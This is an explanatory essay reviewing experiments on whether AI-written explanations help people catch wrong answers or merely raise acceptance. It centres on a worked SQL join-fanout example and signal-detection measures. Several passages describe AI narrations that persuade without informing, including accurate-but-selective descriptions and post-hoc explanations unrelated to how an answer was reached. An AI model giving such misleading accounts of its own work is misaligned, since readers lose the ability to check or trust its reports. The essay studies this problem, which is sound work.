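# How fluent explanations lead people to accept wrong AI data analyses

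## How an AI data analysis reaches its reader, and how acceptance is measured

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can analyse data for people who do not program. Someone types a question about sales or hospital admissions in ordinary language, the model writes a short program that computes an answer from stored data, and the person gets back a number with some prose around it. This prose, called the narration, describes what the system did, what the result was and what it means. Narration is one kind of explanation, which is any text a system gives as the reason for its answer, whether that is a sales figure, a diagnosis or a quiz answer.

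AI data analyses are sometimes wrong, and the wrong ones come with explanations too. Many experiments have tested whether explanations help people tell good AI answers from bad ones or simply make them agree more often. Most used quiz questions, predictions or advice, and few used data analyses. This gap matters because a wrong data analysis can look exactly like a right one. A wrong answer to a geography question may contradict something the reader remembers, but the reader has no such memory to check an average order value of $55 against.

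### From request to narration

An AI data analysis has four layers: the request, the code or query, the computed result and the narration. Microsoft describes how a request passes through these layers in its documentation for the Fabric data agent, a tool that lets employees query their organisation's databases in English. The agent checks the request against security rules and permissions, picks a data source and rephrases the question. Another tool turns the rephrased question into a query and validates it. The agent then runs the query and formats the result as readable text, which may include tables and summaries.

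Here, "validates" means only checking that the query is well formed and obeys security and content policies. A query can pass and still compute something the user didn't ask for. Microsoft aims the product at people without technical expertise, and also warns that it might return incorrect answers.

Such a person mostly sees the last two layers on the screen. According to Databricks' *Use a Genie space to explore business data*, the help page for a similar chat tool called Genie, a response can include a short plain-language summary and a table of results. An expandable section outlines how Genie interpreted the question, and the query appears only when the user clicks "Show code". Databricks tells users to check the accuracy of the responses. This advice is sound, but it does not specify what a user who cannot read the code should check them against.

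A reader without programming skills knows what the request meant, having written it. However, the Fabric agent generates its query from the rephrased question, so a requirement can be lost before the query is written. The reader can roughly check whether the result is plausible. For example, a negative order value is obviously wrong, and so is an average larger than the largest order. The reader can also understand the narration and compare it with the request and the result. But the most important comparison is between the narration and the query, and because the reader cannot read the query, they have to trust that the two match.

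Researchers who build and study AI data analysis systems assume that people take the results on trust. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, observe that analysts often use the numbers from text-to-SQL systems, which turn ordinary questions into database queries, without reading the query. These users can see when a query crashes, so the danger is a faulty query that runs and returns a believable number. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, illustrate this with an invented analyst who wants to know how many distinct products customers bought in November and later returned. The assistant answers 5, and he accepts this after reading the explanation and skimming the code. The right answer is 2, because the assistant counted units instead of distinct products. He discovers the error only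 when he compares notes with two colleagues who did the work by hand. In the study itself, two of the 22 analysts preferred the prose explanation to the code because they could not fully follow the code.

### The $70 question and the $55 answer

For example, a shop owner asks, "What was the average value of our November orders?" The shop keeps its data in a database, which is a set of tables, and one of these tables lists orders. SQL is the standard language for querying such tables.

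| order_id | order_date | order_value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2025-11-04 | 100 |
| B | 2025-11-18 | 40 |

The other table lists payments. The customer behind order A paid at once, and the customer behind order B paid in three instalments.

| payment_id | order_id | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 |
| 2 | B | 20 |
| 3 | B | 10 |
| 4 | B | 10 |

The right query needs only the orders.

```sql
SELECT AVG(order_value)
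FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2025-11-01' AND '2025-11-30';
```

AVG is an aggregation, an operation that boils many rows down to one number. Here it takes 100 and 40 and returns 70.

Suppose the system also uses the payments table, perhaps to exclude unpaid orders. It adds that table with a join, which matches the rows of two tables on a column they share.

```sql
SELECT AVG(o.order_value)
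FROM orders AS o
JOIN payments AS p ON p.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.order_date BETWEEN '2025-11-01' AND '2025-11-30';
```

The join produces one row for every matching pair of order and payment. Order B has three payments, so it appears in three rows, each with the order's full value.

| order_id | order_value | payment_id |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 3 |
| B | 40 | 4 |

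AVG then averages four rows, although the shop had only two orders, and returns (100 + 3 × 40) / 4 = $55. The database reports no error because it cannot detect this kind of mistake.

The owner can't spot the error from the number either, because it lies between the smallest and largest orders, as an average should. If both customers had paid in full at once, the same query would have returned the correct $70, so the owner could test it on a month without instalments, find that it works and keep using it. The size and direction of the error depend on which customers pay in instalments. If the $100 order had been the one paid that way, the result would have been (3 × 100 + 40) / 4 = $85.

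Database specialists call this a join fanout, and it long predates language models. In *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them*, Huang, Damalapati and Wu (2023) give the example of a company that spent $500 on a Google advertisement and $600 on a Facebook one. Two users saw the Google advertisement, so joining costs to views counts the $500 twice, and the total comes to $1,600 instead of $1,100. Huang and colleagues also surveyed five commercial tools and found that two select which tables to join by rules the analyst never sees, and so get a simple revenue question wrong.

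Experts also make mistakes when they write queries by hand. BIRD, a widely used test of text-to-SQL systems, includes a question about how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. Xu and colleagues report that the benchmark's reference query counts joined rows and returns 2,260. The correct answer, which counts each account once, is 55.

Repeated rows are not always a mistake, which is part of why no simple rule catches the ones that are. Huang and colleagues note that an item's price should appear once for every purchase when computing revenue. *Measures in SQL* (2024), a proposal for extending the language, discusses an average of customers' ages that counts each customer once per order, and concludes that the right average depends on what the number is for. Even the $55 would be correct if the owner had wanted an average that counts each order once for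 each of the shop's four payments, but the owner asked about the two orders.

The system now has to put its result into words. It might write, "The average November order was $55." This sentence is false, but it fits the request perfectly because it repeats the request's wording and adds a number. The wording would be the same whatever the query had done, so it is useless as a check.

Or the system might write, "I joined November orders to payments, then averaged order value. The result is $55." This description is faithful, meaning that it correctly states what the query computed. To notice the error, a reader has to know that the join repeats an order once per payment and that some customers pay in instalments. A database engineer might become suspicious at the word "payments", but the shop owner may well take it as a sign of thoroughness, since the system used two tables when one might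 have been enough.

A better narration would be "I averaged 4 rows, which come from 2 orders." It is as short and accurate as the faithful description above, and an owner who doesn't know SQL could notice something odd and ask about it. The problem with the description above is therefore its choice of true facts.

Some evidence suggests that current models describe their analyses faithfully more often than not. Xu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and when a model stated its interpretation of a request, the statement matched the SQL in 99–100% of responses. However, another model judged the matches, and the requests tested silent choices (decisions about a calculation that the request left open and the system settled without saying so) rather than plain blunders like the one above. Still, if the figure is roughly right for ordinary use, more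 truthful narration will not remove much of the risk.

### Accepting more and judging better

Testing whether either narration would fool the shop owner requires a measure of acceptance. Acceptance is a person's judgment that an AI answer is correct, or the decision to use it. Overreliance is acceptance of a wrong answer. Some authors use the term more broadly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, also counts handing a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate. The narrower definition is enough for a number from a database, such as the $55, because the owner either uses it or doesn't.

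An experimenter who knows which AI answers are right can show people a mix of right and wrong ones and compute two rates. The hit rate is the share of right answers that people accept. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers they accept, so it measures overreliance. Both names come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people who receive AI advice.

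In signal detection theory, each answer gives the reader an impression of being right, which varies in strength. Right answers leave a somewhat stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and some wrong answers look excellent. The reader accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a private threshold. Discrimination and willingness to accept can differ separately between readers, or within one reader before and after an explanation. Discrimination is how far apart right and wrong answers lie in the reader's impression. It is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the reader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The reader's overall willingness to accept depends on where the threshold sits, which is measured by the criterion, c. A criterion of zero puts the threshold halfway between the two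 groups, a negative one means the reader leans towards accepting, and a positive one towards rejecting.

With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.75) is about 0.67. The formulas assume that impressions of right answers vary as much as impressions of wrong answers.

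Suppose a reader accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and an explanation raises those rates to 75% and 55%. The formulas show that discrimination has barely changed and the threshold has dropped. The 15-point rise would look like a success to anyone who checked only the right answers and an equally large failure to anyone who checked only the wrong ones. An explanation that helped the reader spot errors would produce a different pattern, as in the last row.

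| Reader | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| With an explanation that persuades | 75% | 55% | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| With an explanation that exposes errors | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |

The increase from 0.51 to 0.55 is too small to support a conclusion. By a rough calculation, an experiment would need more than ten thousand judgments of each kind to distinguish the two values.

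Accuracy, the share of answers that a reader judges correctly, can rise even when the reader accepts more wrong answers. Suppose the system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Before reading the explanations, the reader accepts 48 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 60 correct judgments. After reading them, the reader accepts 60 right answers and rejects 9 wrong ones, which makes 69. Accuracy has risen by nine percentage points, but the reader now accepts 11 wrong answers instead of 8.

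Real data contain the same pattern, though the clearest example so far involves machines. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models that grade other models' answers. Plausible explanations made these judges accept both right and wrong answers more often, with no clear average change in their ability to tell the two apart. The accuracy of one judge, Gemma 3-27B, rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points while its rate of catching wrong answers fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points. This isn't evidence about people, but it shows that an experimenter who reports only accuracy can miss a drop in how often wrong answers are caught.

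A lower threshold for accepting AI analyses can be useful. Berger and colleagues show with their model that taking more of the AI's advice improves the final decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person. A shop owner who rejected every AI analysis would never accept a wrong one, but would also have no numbers to use. But a reader whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes is doing that job worse if they now catch 9 out of 20 when they used to catch 12.

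Studies also differ in whether they ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, which matters for data analysis. Many experiments on advice do this and then record who switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. This method measures nothing when the person and the AI agree from the start. Berger and colleagues also compute their rates only from disagreements. Across ten datasets, from skin cancer to deepfake videos, people adopted correct opposing advice in 34% of cases and incorrect opposing advice in about 20%. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63, so by this measure people tend to keep their own answers.

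People ask for an average because they don't know it, so the shop owner has no earlier answer to weigh against the $55. Overreliance in the advice experiments means abandoning a correct belief, whereas for a data analysis it usually means failing to notice that something is wrong. A rate of overreliance measured in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to the other.

It matters whether narration changes how well readers tell correct analyses from wrong ones (d′), or only how willing they are to accept an analysis. If it raises d′, systems should offer more of it, and the shop owner is better off reading it than seeing the number alone. If it only lowers the threshold for acceptance, each added sentence makes the $70 and the $55 easier to believe by about the same amount. Experiments on quiz questions, predictions and advice can test this, but their results may not hold for a reader who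 has no guess of their own and cannot read the query that produced the number.

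## The case that explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, asked whether explanations help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. They found that explanations made people agree with the AI's recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cite this as one of many similar results and test whether it holds for text written by a language model.

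According to this argument, people who cannot check an answer have to judge it by what comes with it, usually an explanation. A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, so the explanations for its wrong answers are about as good as those for its right ones. A fluent explanation makes an answer seem more likely to be true. If this happens equally for right and wrong answers, readers' threshold for accepting an answer (c) falls, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) does not change.

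Kim and colleagues point to psychology experiments in which people found explanations compelling even when the text had little content, or content that experts judged irrelevant. People also rely more on superficial cues, such as fluency, when they are short of time or knowledge. Developers train their models on human preferences, and people prefer long answers, so length and tone may make an answer more persuasive regardless of its content.

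This claim is about the explanations a chatbot gives by default, when the reader has no good way of checking them. Other explanations could still help, since a visible mistake in one could warn the reader, and so could an explanation that makes the answer easy to check.

### Quiz questions that most people get wrong

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. When its first reply was right, participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of 34 cases. When its first reply was wrong, they agreed in 9 of 13, and their confidence in those nine cases averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 when they agreed with a right answer. The sample is small, and ChatGPT gave explanations by default, so these observations can't isolate the effect of the explanations.

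For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They used two National Geographic children's books to write 32 factual questions with two possible answers each, and kept the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. One of these asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, the researchers told ChatGPT that the right answer was correct and asked it why, and did the same with the wrong answer. This gave them an argument for both answers to every question, from the same model and in the same style.

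The researchers told participants that these responses came from Theta, a fictional AI system. Each person answered eight questions. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without links to three web sources, and everyone saw each of the eight combinations once. The researchers didn't tell anyone that Theta was right only half the time. They also didn't ask for an answer before showing Theta's, so participants, like the shop owner, had no earlier answer to defend. The study counted Theta's answer as accepted if the participant's final answer matched it.

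The acceptance rates below come from Kim and colleagues. The values of d′ and c, calculated with the formulas given earlier, are rough because they pool different people and questions.

| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
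| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d′ in the first two rows means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, since a wrong answer sounds right when it matches a false belief that most people hold.

Explanations raised acceptance in all four comparisons. Without sources, they added 11 points on right answers and 4.6 on wrong ones. With sources, they added 6.5 and 8.7 points, respectively. The criterion fell by about a quarter in both conditions, while d′ rose a little in one and fell a little in the other. These results are close to what we would expect if explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

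The effect on right answers without sources is statistically solid (p = 0.002, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large). The effect on wrong answers is less certain. If all judgments were independent, the 4.6-point rise would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so there may be no effect. Averaging the comparisons with and without sources gives a rise of about 7 points, give or take 5. That rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

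Explanations affected other measures more. Without sources, an explanation raised participants' confidence in their final answer from 4.55 to 5.26 out of 7 when Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones. A similar drop would make the shop owner less likely to find the error, since the best chance of finding it is to ask something like "why are there four rows?"

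Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Explained right answers scored 5.52 out of 7, and explained wrong answers scored 5.51. This is the study's best evidence for the central step of the argument, because participants found the wrong answers almost exactly as well justified as the right ones.

The result may be due less to explanations persuading people than to bare answers putting them off. In their comments, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one complained that single-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Everyone in this experiment saw both kinds of answer, so the bare ones may have looked broken by comparison. The next two experiments avoid this problem by showing each person only one kind.

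### Sources and contradictions

Unlike explanations, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding links to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so d′ rose by almost 0.5. When Theta also gave an explanation, links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 6 points. Adding an explanation to a sourced answer undid most of the benefit on wrong answers.

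Links helped a surprising amount, given that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a link answered correctly 37% of the time and accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. Those who had links but ignored them answered correctly 24% of the time. But participants chose whether to click, and the careful ones may have done better anyway. The links in this experiment were also real and mostly led to accurate pages, which isn't guaranteed with a chatbot in everyday use.

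Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil started with the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). They accepted about 73% when there was no explanation.

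So contradictions help, but seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions with contradictions may have differed from the other nine in other ways too. They expected most readers to be able to notice the contradictions, because the texts were short and needed no special knowledge, and they warn that a contradiction in a long technical text might have no effect. A narration such as "I averaged 4 rows, which come from 2 orders" also works only if the reader notices the mismatch.

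### Exam problems and the measure of false trust

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems that participants mostly couldn't solve. The problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, and the participants had finished high school. People with that education can follow an explanation about an integral without being able to check the answer, so they are a better stand-in for the shop owner than quiz players with a hunch.

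The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long stretch of intermediate text, its reasoning trace, before it answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
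- the answer with a one-sided post-hoc explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against it

The table gives the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report and their own measure of false trust. The d′ and c values are again calculated from the formulas.

| Condition | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | False trust | d′ | c |
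|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The paper also reports precision (P), the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is another name for the hit rate H. Since half the answers were wrong, the false-alarm rate should be

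F = H × (1 − P) / P

For the one-sided explanation this gives 75.0% × 0.438 / 0.562, or about 58%. The figures for the other conditions are 53% for the answer alone, 55% for the trace, 52% for the summary and 47% for the two-sided explanation. The hit rates in this second set of figures are 61%, 75%, 76%, 65% and 68%, in the order of the table. The two sets differ by no more than about a point and a half and show the same pattern.

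According to the abstract, reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "are persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The one-sided explanation fits this description, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. But the reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, which gave its readers the highest d′ in the table.

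Palod and colleagues go further in their introduction, claiming that traces and post-hoc explanations "significantly increased" false trust compared with the answer alone. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest when people saw only the answer. In a footnote, they suggest that people with limited knowledge could not tell right from wrong answers in that condition. This is a fair explanation of the result, but it implies that people did better in the other conditions.

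The confusion comes from false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which differs from overreliance, the rate at which people accept wrong answers. In a hypothetical set of 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people who see only the answers accept 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 47% of the answers they accept are wrong. With a one-sided explanation, they accept 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones, and the share falls to 44%. False trust falls even though they accept four more wrong answers, because they also accept 14 more right ones. A manager who wants to know how many of the analyses in use are wrong needs false trust, but predicting whether readers will catch the next error requires the acceptance rate for wrong answers.

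Palod and colleagues also say the two-sided explanation was the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone. By their figures, people did this with the summary too, though to a lesser extent.

These comparisons use roughly 100 right and 100 wrong answers per condition, and the results section reports no significance tests. Even if each judgment were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about 13 points for right answers and 14 for wrong ones. The 14- and 15-point rises on right answers barely exceed that margin. On wrong answers, every difference from the answer-alone condition is well within it, including the 7-point drop for two-sided explanations. The margin on a difference in d′ is about half a point, larger than any difference in the table. The experiment therefore can't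 rank the kinds of explanation or show that any of them raised overreliance.

Two-sided explanations still deserve a larger trial. They left the criterion unchanged and seem to have raised d′, as an explanation that exposes errors would. It isn't obvious how they do this. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that somebody might make, like getting a sign wrong. None of them was in the answer. Objections this generic could accompany any answer. They don't seem to have only made people warier in general, though, because that would have lowered the acceptance rate for right answers, which was 7 points higher than with bare answers.

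The study's most worrying finding is that people felt they understood the AI's process from explanations that could not have described it. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83.0% of the time for one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the time for reasoning traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations from the question and the answer alone, without access to how R1 had reached that answer.

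When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted it 35.6% of the time and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. This is only a correlation, and people may call a trace helpful because they already believe the answer. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations as at least a partly faithful account of how it had arrived at its answers.

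### Used cars and a null result on wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a more practical task. In it, 240 people in Germany and Austria looked at photographs, specifications and asking prices of used cars, and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. All of them had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were professionals. They saw GPT-5.1's verdict on every car, and half of them also saw an explanation of one or two sentences. Three independent car experts had set the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that GPT-5.1 was right on exactly 75% of them.

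When the AI was right, explanations raised acceptance from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). When it was wrong, participants accepted its answer 60.0% of the time without explanations and 62.3% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.52).

Mishra and colleagues found that explanations raised acceptance of right advice by 4.7 percentage points, but their results don't show that explanations did this without also raising acceptance of wrong advice. Converted into percentage points, their 95% confidence interval for wrong advice runs from a fall in acceptance of about 4 points to a rise of about 8, a range that includes the 4.7-point rise for right advice. They also tested directly whether explanations affected the two kinds of advice differently, and found no sign of it (p = 0.40). These results support their warning that the study doesn't show people telling good advice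 from bad more than their description of the effect of explanations as "more targeted" than that of another feature they tested.

The result on wrong advice is less precise partly because the AI was right three times out of four, so only 960 of the 3,840 judgments concerned wrong advice. Reliably detecting a five-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers would take around 1,500 such judgments with explanations and another 1,500 without. Mishra and colleagues had 480 of each, Kim and colleagues 616 of each, and Palod and colleagues about 100 per condition. None of these experiments was large enough to rule out a modest increase in overreliance.

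The null result is more informative about benefits. If explanations had exposed the AI's errors, people who read them would have overridden wrong advice more often, and the interval extends only to an improvement of about 4 points. For these cars and these explanations, any help with catching errors was small. That may be because the researchers did not let explanations of the overall verdict mention any conflict between the photographs and the specifications. Such a conflict might have made a buyer suspicious.

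Explanations improved people's decisions overall by about 3 percentage points. Persuasion alone can do this when the adviser is more accurate than the person advised. Participants who saw only the verdict decided correctly 61.8% of the time, and would have scored 75% by accepting everything. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues in which AI help improved performance on average, but explanations added nothing beyond the AI's prediction. Explanations that only made people more willing to accept the AI's answers could also show no added benefit on average, if they helped in some experiments and hurt in others.

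The experiment's other feature supports the pessimistic view most clearly. Half the participants also saw two separate verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When they disagreed, showing them barely changed acceptance. Mishra and colleagues had picked the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, but people treated it as confirmation.

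Only eight of the cars had both agreement and wrong advice, so the exact figures may not hold for other cars. Still, this resembles a data analysis tool showing its intermediate results. Both verdicts came from the same model and could share the same blind spot. A narration might likewise report that two separate queries both returned $55. That would reassure the shop owner, but it would not show that the figure was right if both queries joined the payments table.

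### What people stop reading

Explanations may also affect acceptance by replacing something better. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge a language model's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites such as Snopes. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the model had worked from, and had to choose between using its prediction and doing more research. The experiment is also a chapter in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

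In all three groups, people named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the model was right or wrong. But people who had explanations used the documents less, turning to them mainly when an explanation seemed thin or flawed. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. Kim and colleagues found weak evidence that explanations also reduced the use of sources in their quiz, where slightly fewer people clicked on links when Theta also gave an explanation (p = 0.09).

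If a smooth explanation makes people less likely to look at the evidence, they will miss errors that only the evidence reveals. Explanations would then be harmful even if nobody found them especially convincing. How harmful depends on whether the reader could have used the evidence. When Warren and colleagues piloted their task, participants often became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI, and the researchers had to change the question and add a time limit to make them consider it. The shop owner is unlikely to become absorbed in the evidence for the $55, because it is a SQL query.

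## The case that explanations help readers when they expose errors

Reading a long document or a SQL query takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) explains overreliance as a choice of this kind. A person who receives an AI answer can accept it, check it or do the task alone. Accepting takes no effort but is sometimes a mistake, while the other two options take work and are more likely to give the right answer. People weigh the effort and benefits of each option, often without noticing, and choose whichever seems best.

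On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the AI's answer much less work than doing the task oneself. If checking takes about as much work as the task, most people won't bother, and the explanation can at most persuade them. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation broke its estimate down by ingredient, so checking it meant estimating calories all over again. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, because they seldom let the person verify the AI's answer.

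### Mazes with a path through the wall

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes because they could control how hard each one was. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Checking the path for wall crossings is much quicker than solving a large maze.

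The first study had 340 participants and mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. The table shows the odds of accepting a wrong exit without the path divided by the odds with it, so a ratio above 1 means the path helped. The ratios are converted from the paper's model estimates, which appear from their size to be in log odds.

| Maze | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
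| Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Large | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |

In large mazes, the path clearly reduced overreliance. The ratios also rise with difficulty, as the account predicts. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues say the result for small mazes confirms that the path made no difference there. The interval is far too wide to support that, because it includes the effect they found in large mazes. So the study shows that an explanation can reduce overreliance on a hard task, but it provides weaker evidence that difficulty is the reason.

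The researchers measured acceptance of wrong exits and overall accuracy, but did not separately analyze acceptance of right exits. Overall accuracy rose in the large mazes, and four out of five suggestions were right, so acceptance of right exits fell by less than a quarter as much as acceptance of wrong ones, if it fell at all. The path therefore seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

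A second study gave the same paths as a written list of directions beginning "left, left, up, right". In medium and large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were about five times as high with the written path as with the highlighted one. The written path contained the same information but was no better than no explanation. This suggests that narration may not help readers catch errors either, since it also describes in words a process that happened somewhere else. But if any explanation persuades people, the written paths should have increased overreliance, and they didn't, perhaps because a list of directions isn't very persuasive.

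The researchers then made the AI's mistakes easier to see, using large mazes and 31 new participants. For 16 of them, the path stopped when it hit a wall. They accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion, though not clearly fewer than people who saw the ordinary highlighted path. For the other 15, the path turned blue after the wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Each person saw three wrong suggestions, so this result comes from about 45 judgments and is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 6%. The blue line is also odd, because a system that could detect where it had gone through a wall could have taken another route.

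Payment also affected how often people accepted a wrong exit. In a study of 114 people, the odds were about 2.5 times as high when a correct answer earned one cent as when it earned 50 cents. This fits the idea that people choose how carefully to check.

My main worry about this account is how easily it can explain away a failure, and the paper contains an example. Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried questions about Wikipedia text, with the AI's answer highlighted in one paragraph or in five. They stopped early after seeing no large effect, and concluded that five paragraphs were too easy to skim. They may be right, but anyone can say after a null result that the explanation didn't save enough effort. Testing the account properly requires a separate measure of effort. A fifth study made a start by asking 76 people how much pay they would give up for an explanation, and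 participants valued highlighted paths more than written ones.

### Checking claims against Wikipedia

Mazes are a long way from prose. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran an early test with text from a language model. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, and belonged to one of five groups of 16:

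- the claim alone
- the claim with ten passages from Wikipedia, averaging 188 words each
- the claim with an explanation from ChatGPT, which had read the same passages and gave a verdict
- the claim with a two-sided explanation from ChatGPT
- the claim with both the passages and the one-sided explanation

ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table separates the claims ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong. The d′ and c values are rough calculations that count a participant as accepting ChatGPT's verdict whenever their answer matched it, even if they never saw the verdict.

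| Participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

People with ChatGPT's explanation spent one minute on each claim, compared with two and a half minutes for people with the passages. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 74% and 73%. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with its explanation did worse than people with the passages, and apparently worse than people with no help. That last gap was 14 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could be due to chance.

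The explanation made it easier to reach a decision but not to check it. Any evidence that ChatGPT was wrong was in the passages, and readers of the explanation saw only what ChatGPT had selected from them.

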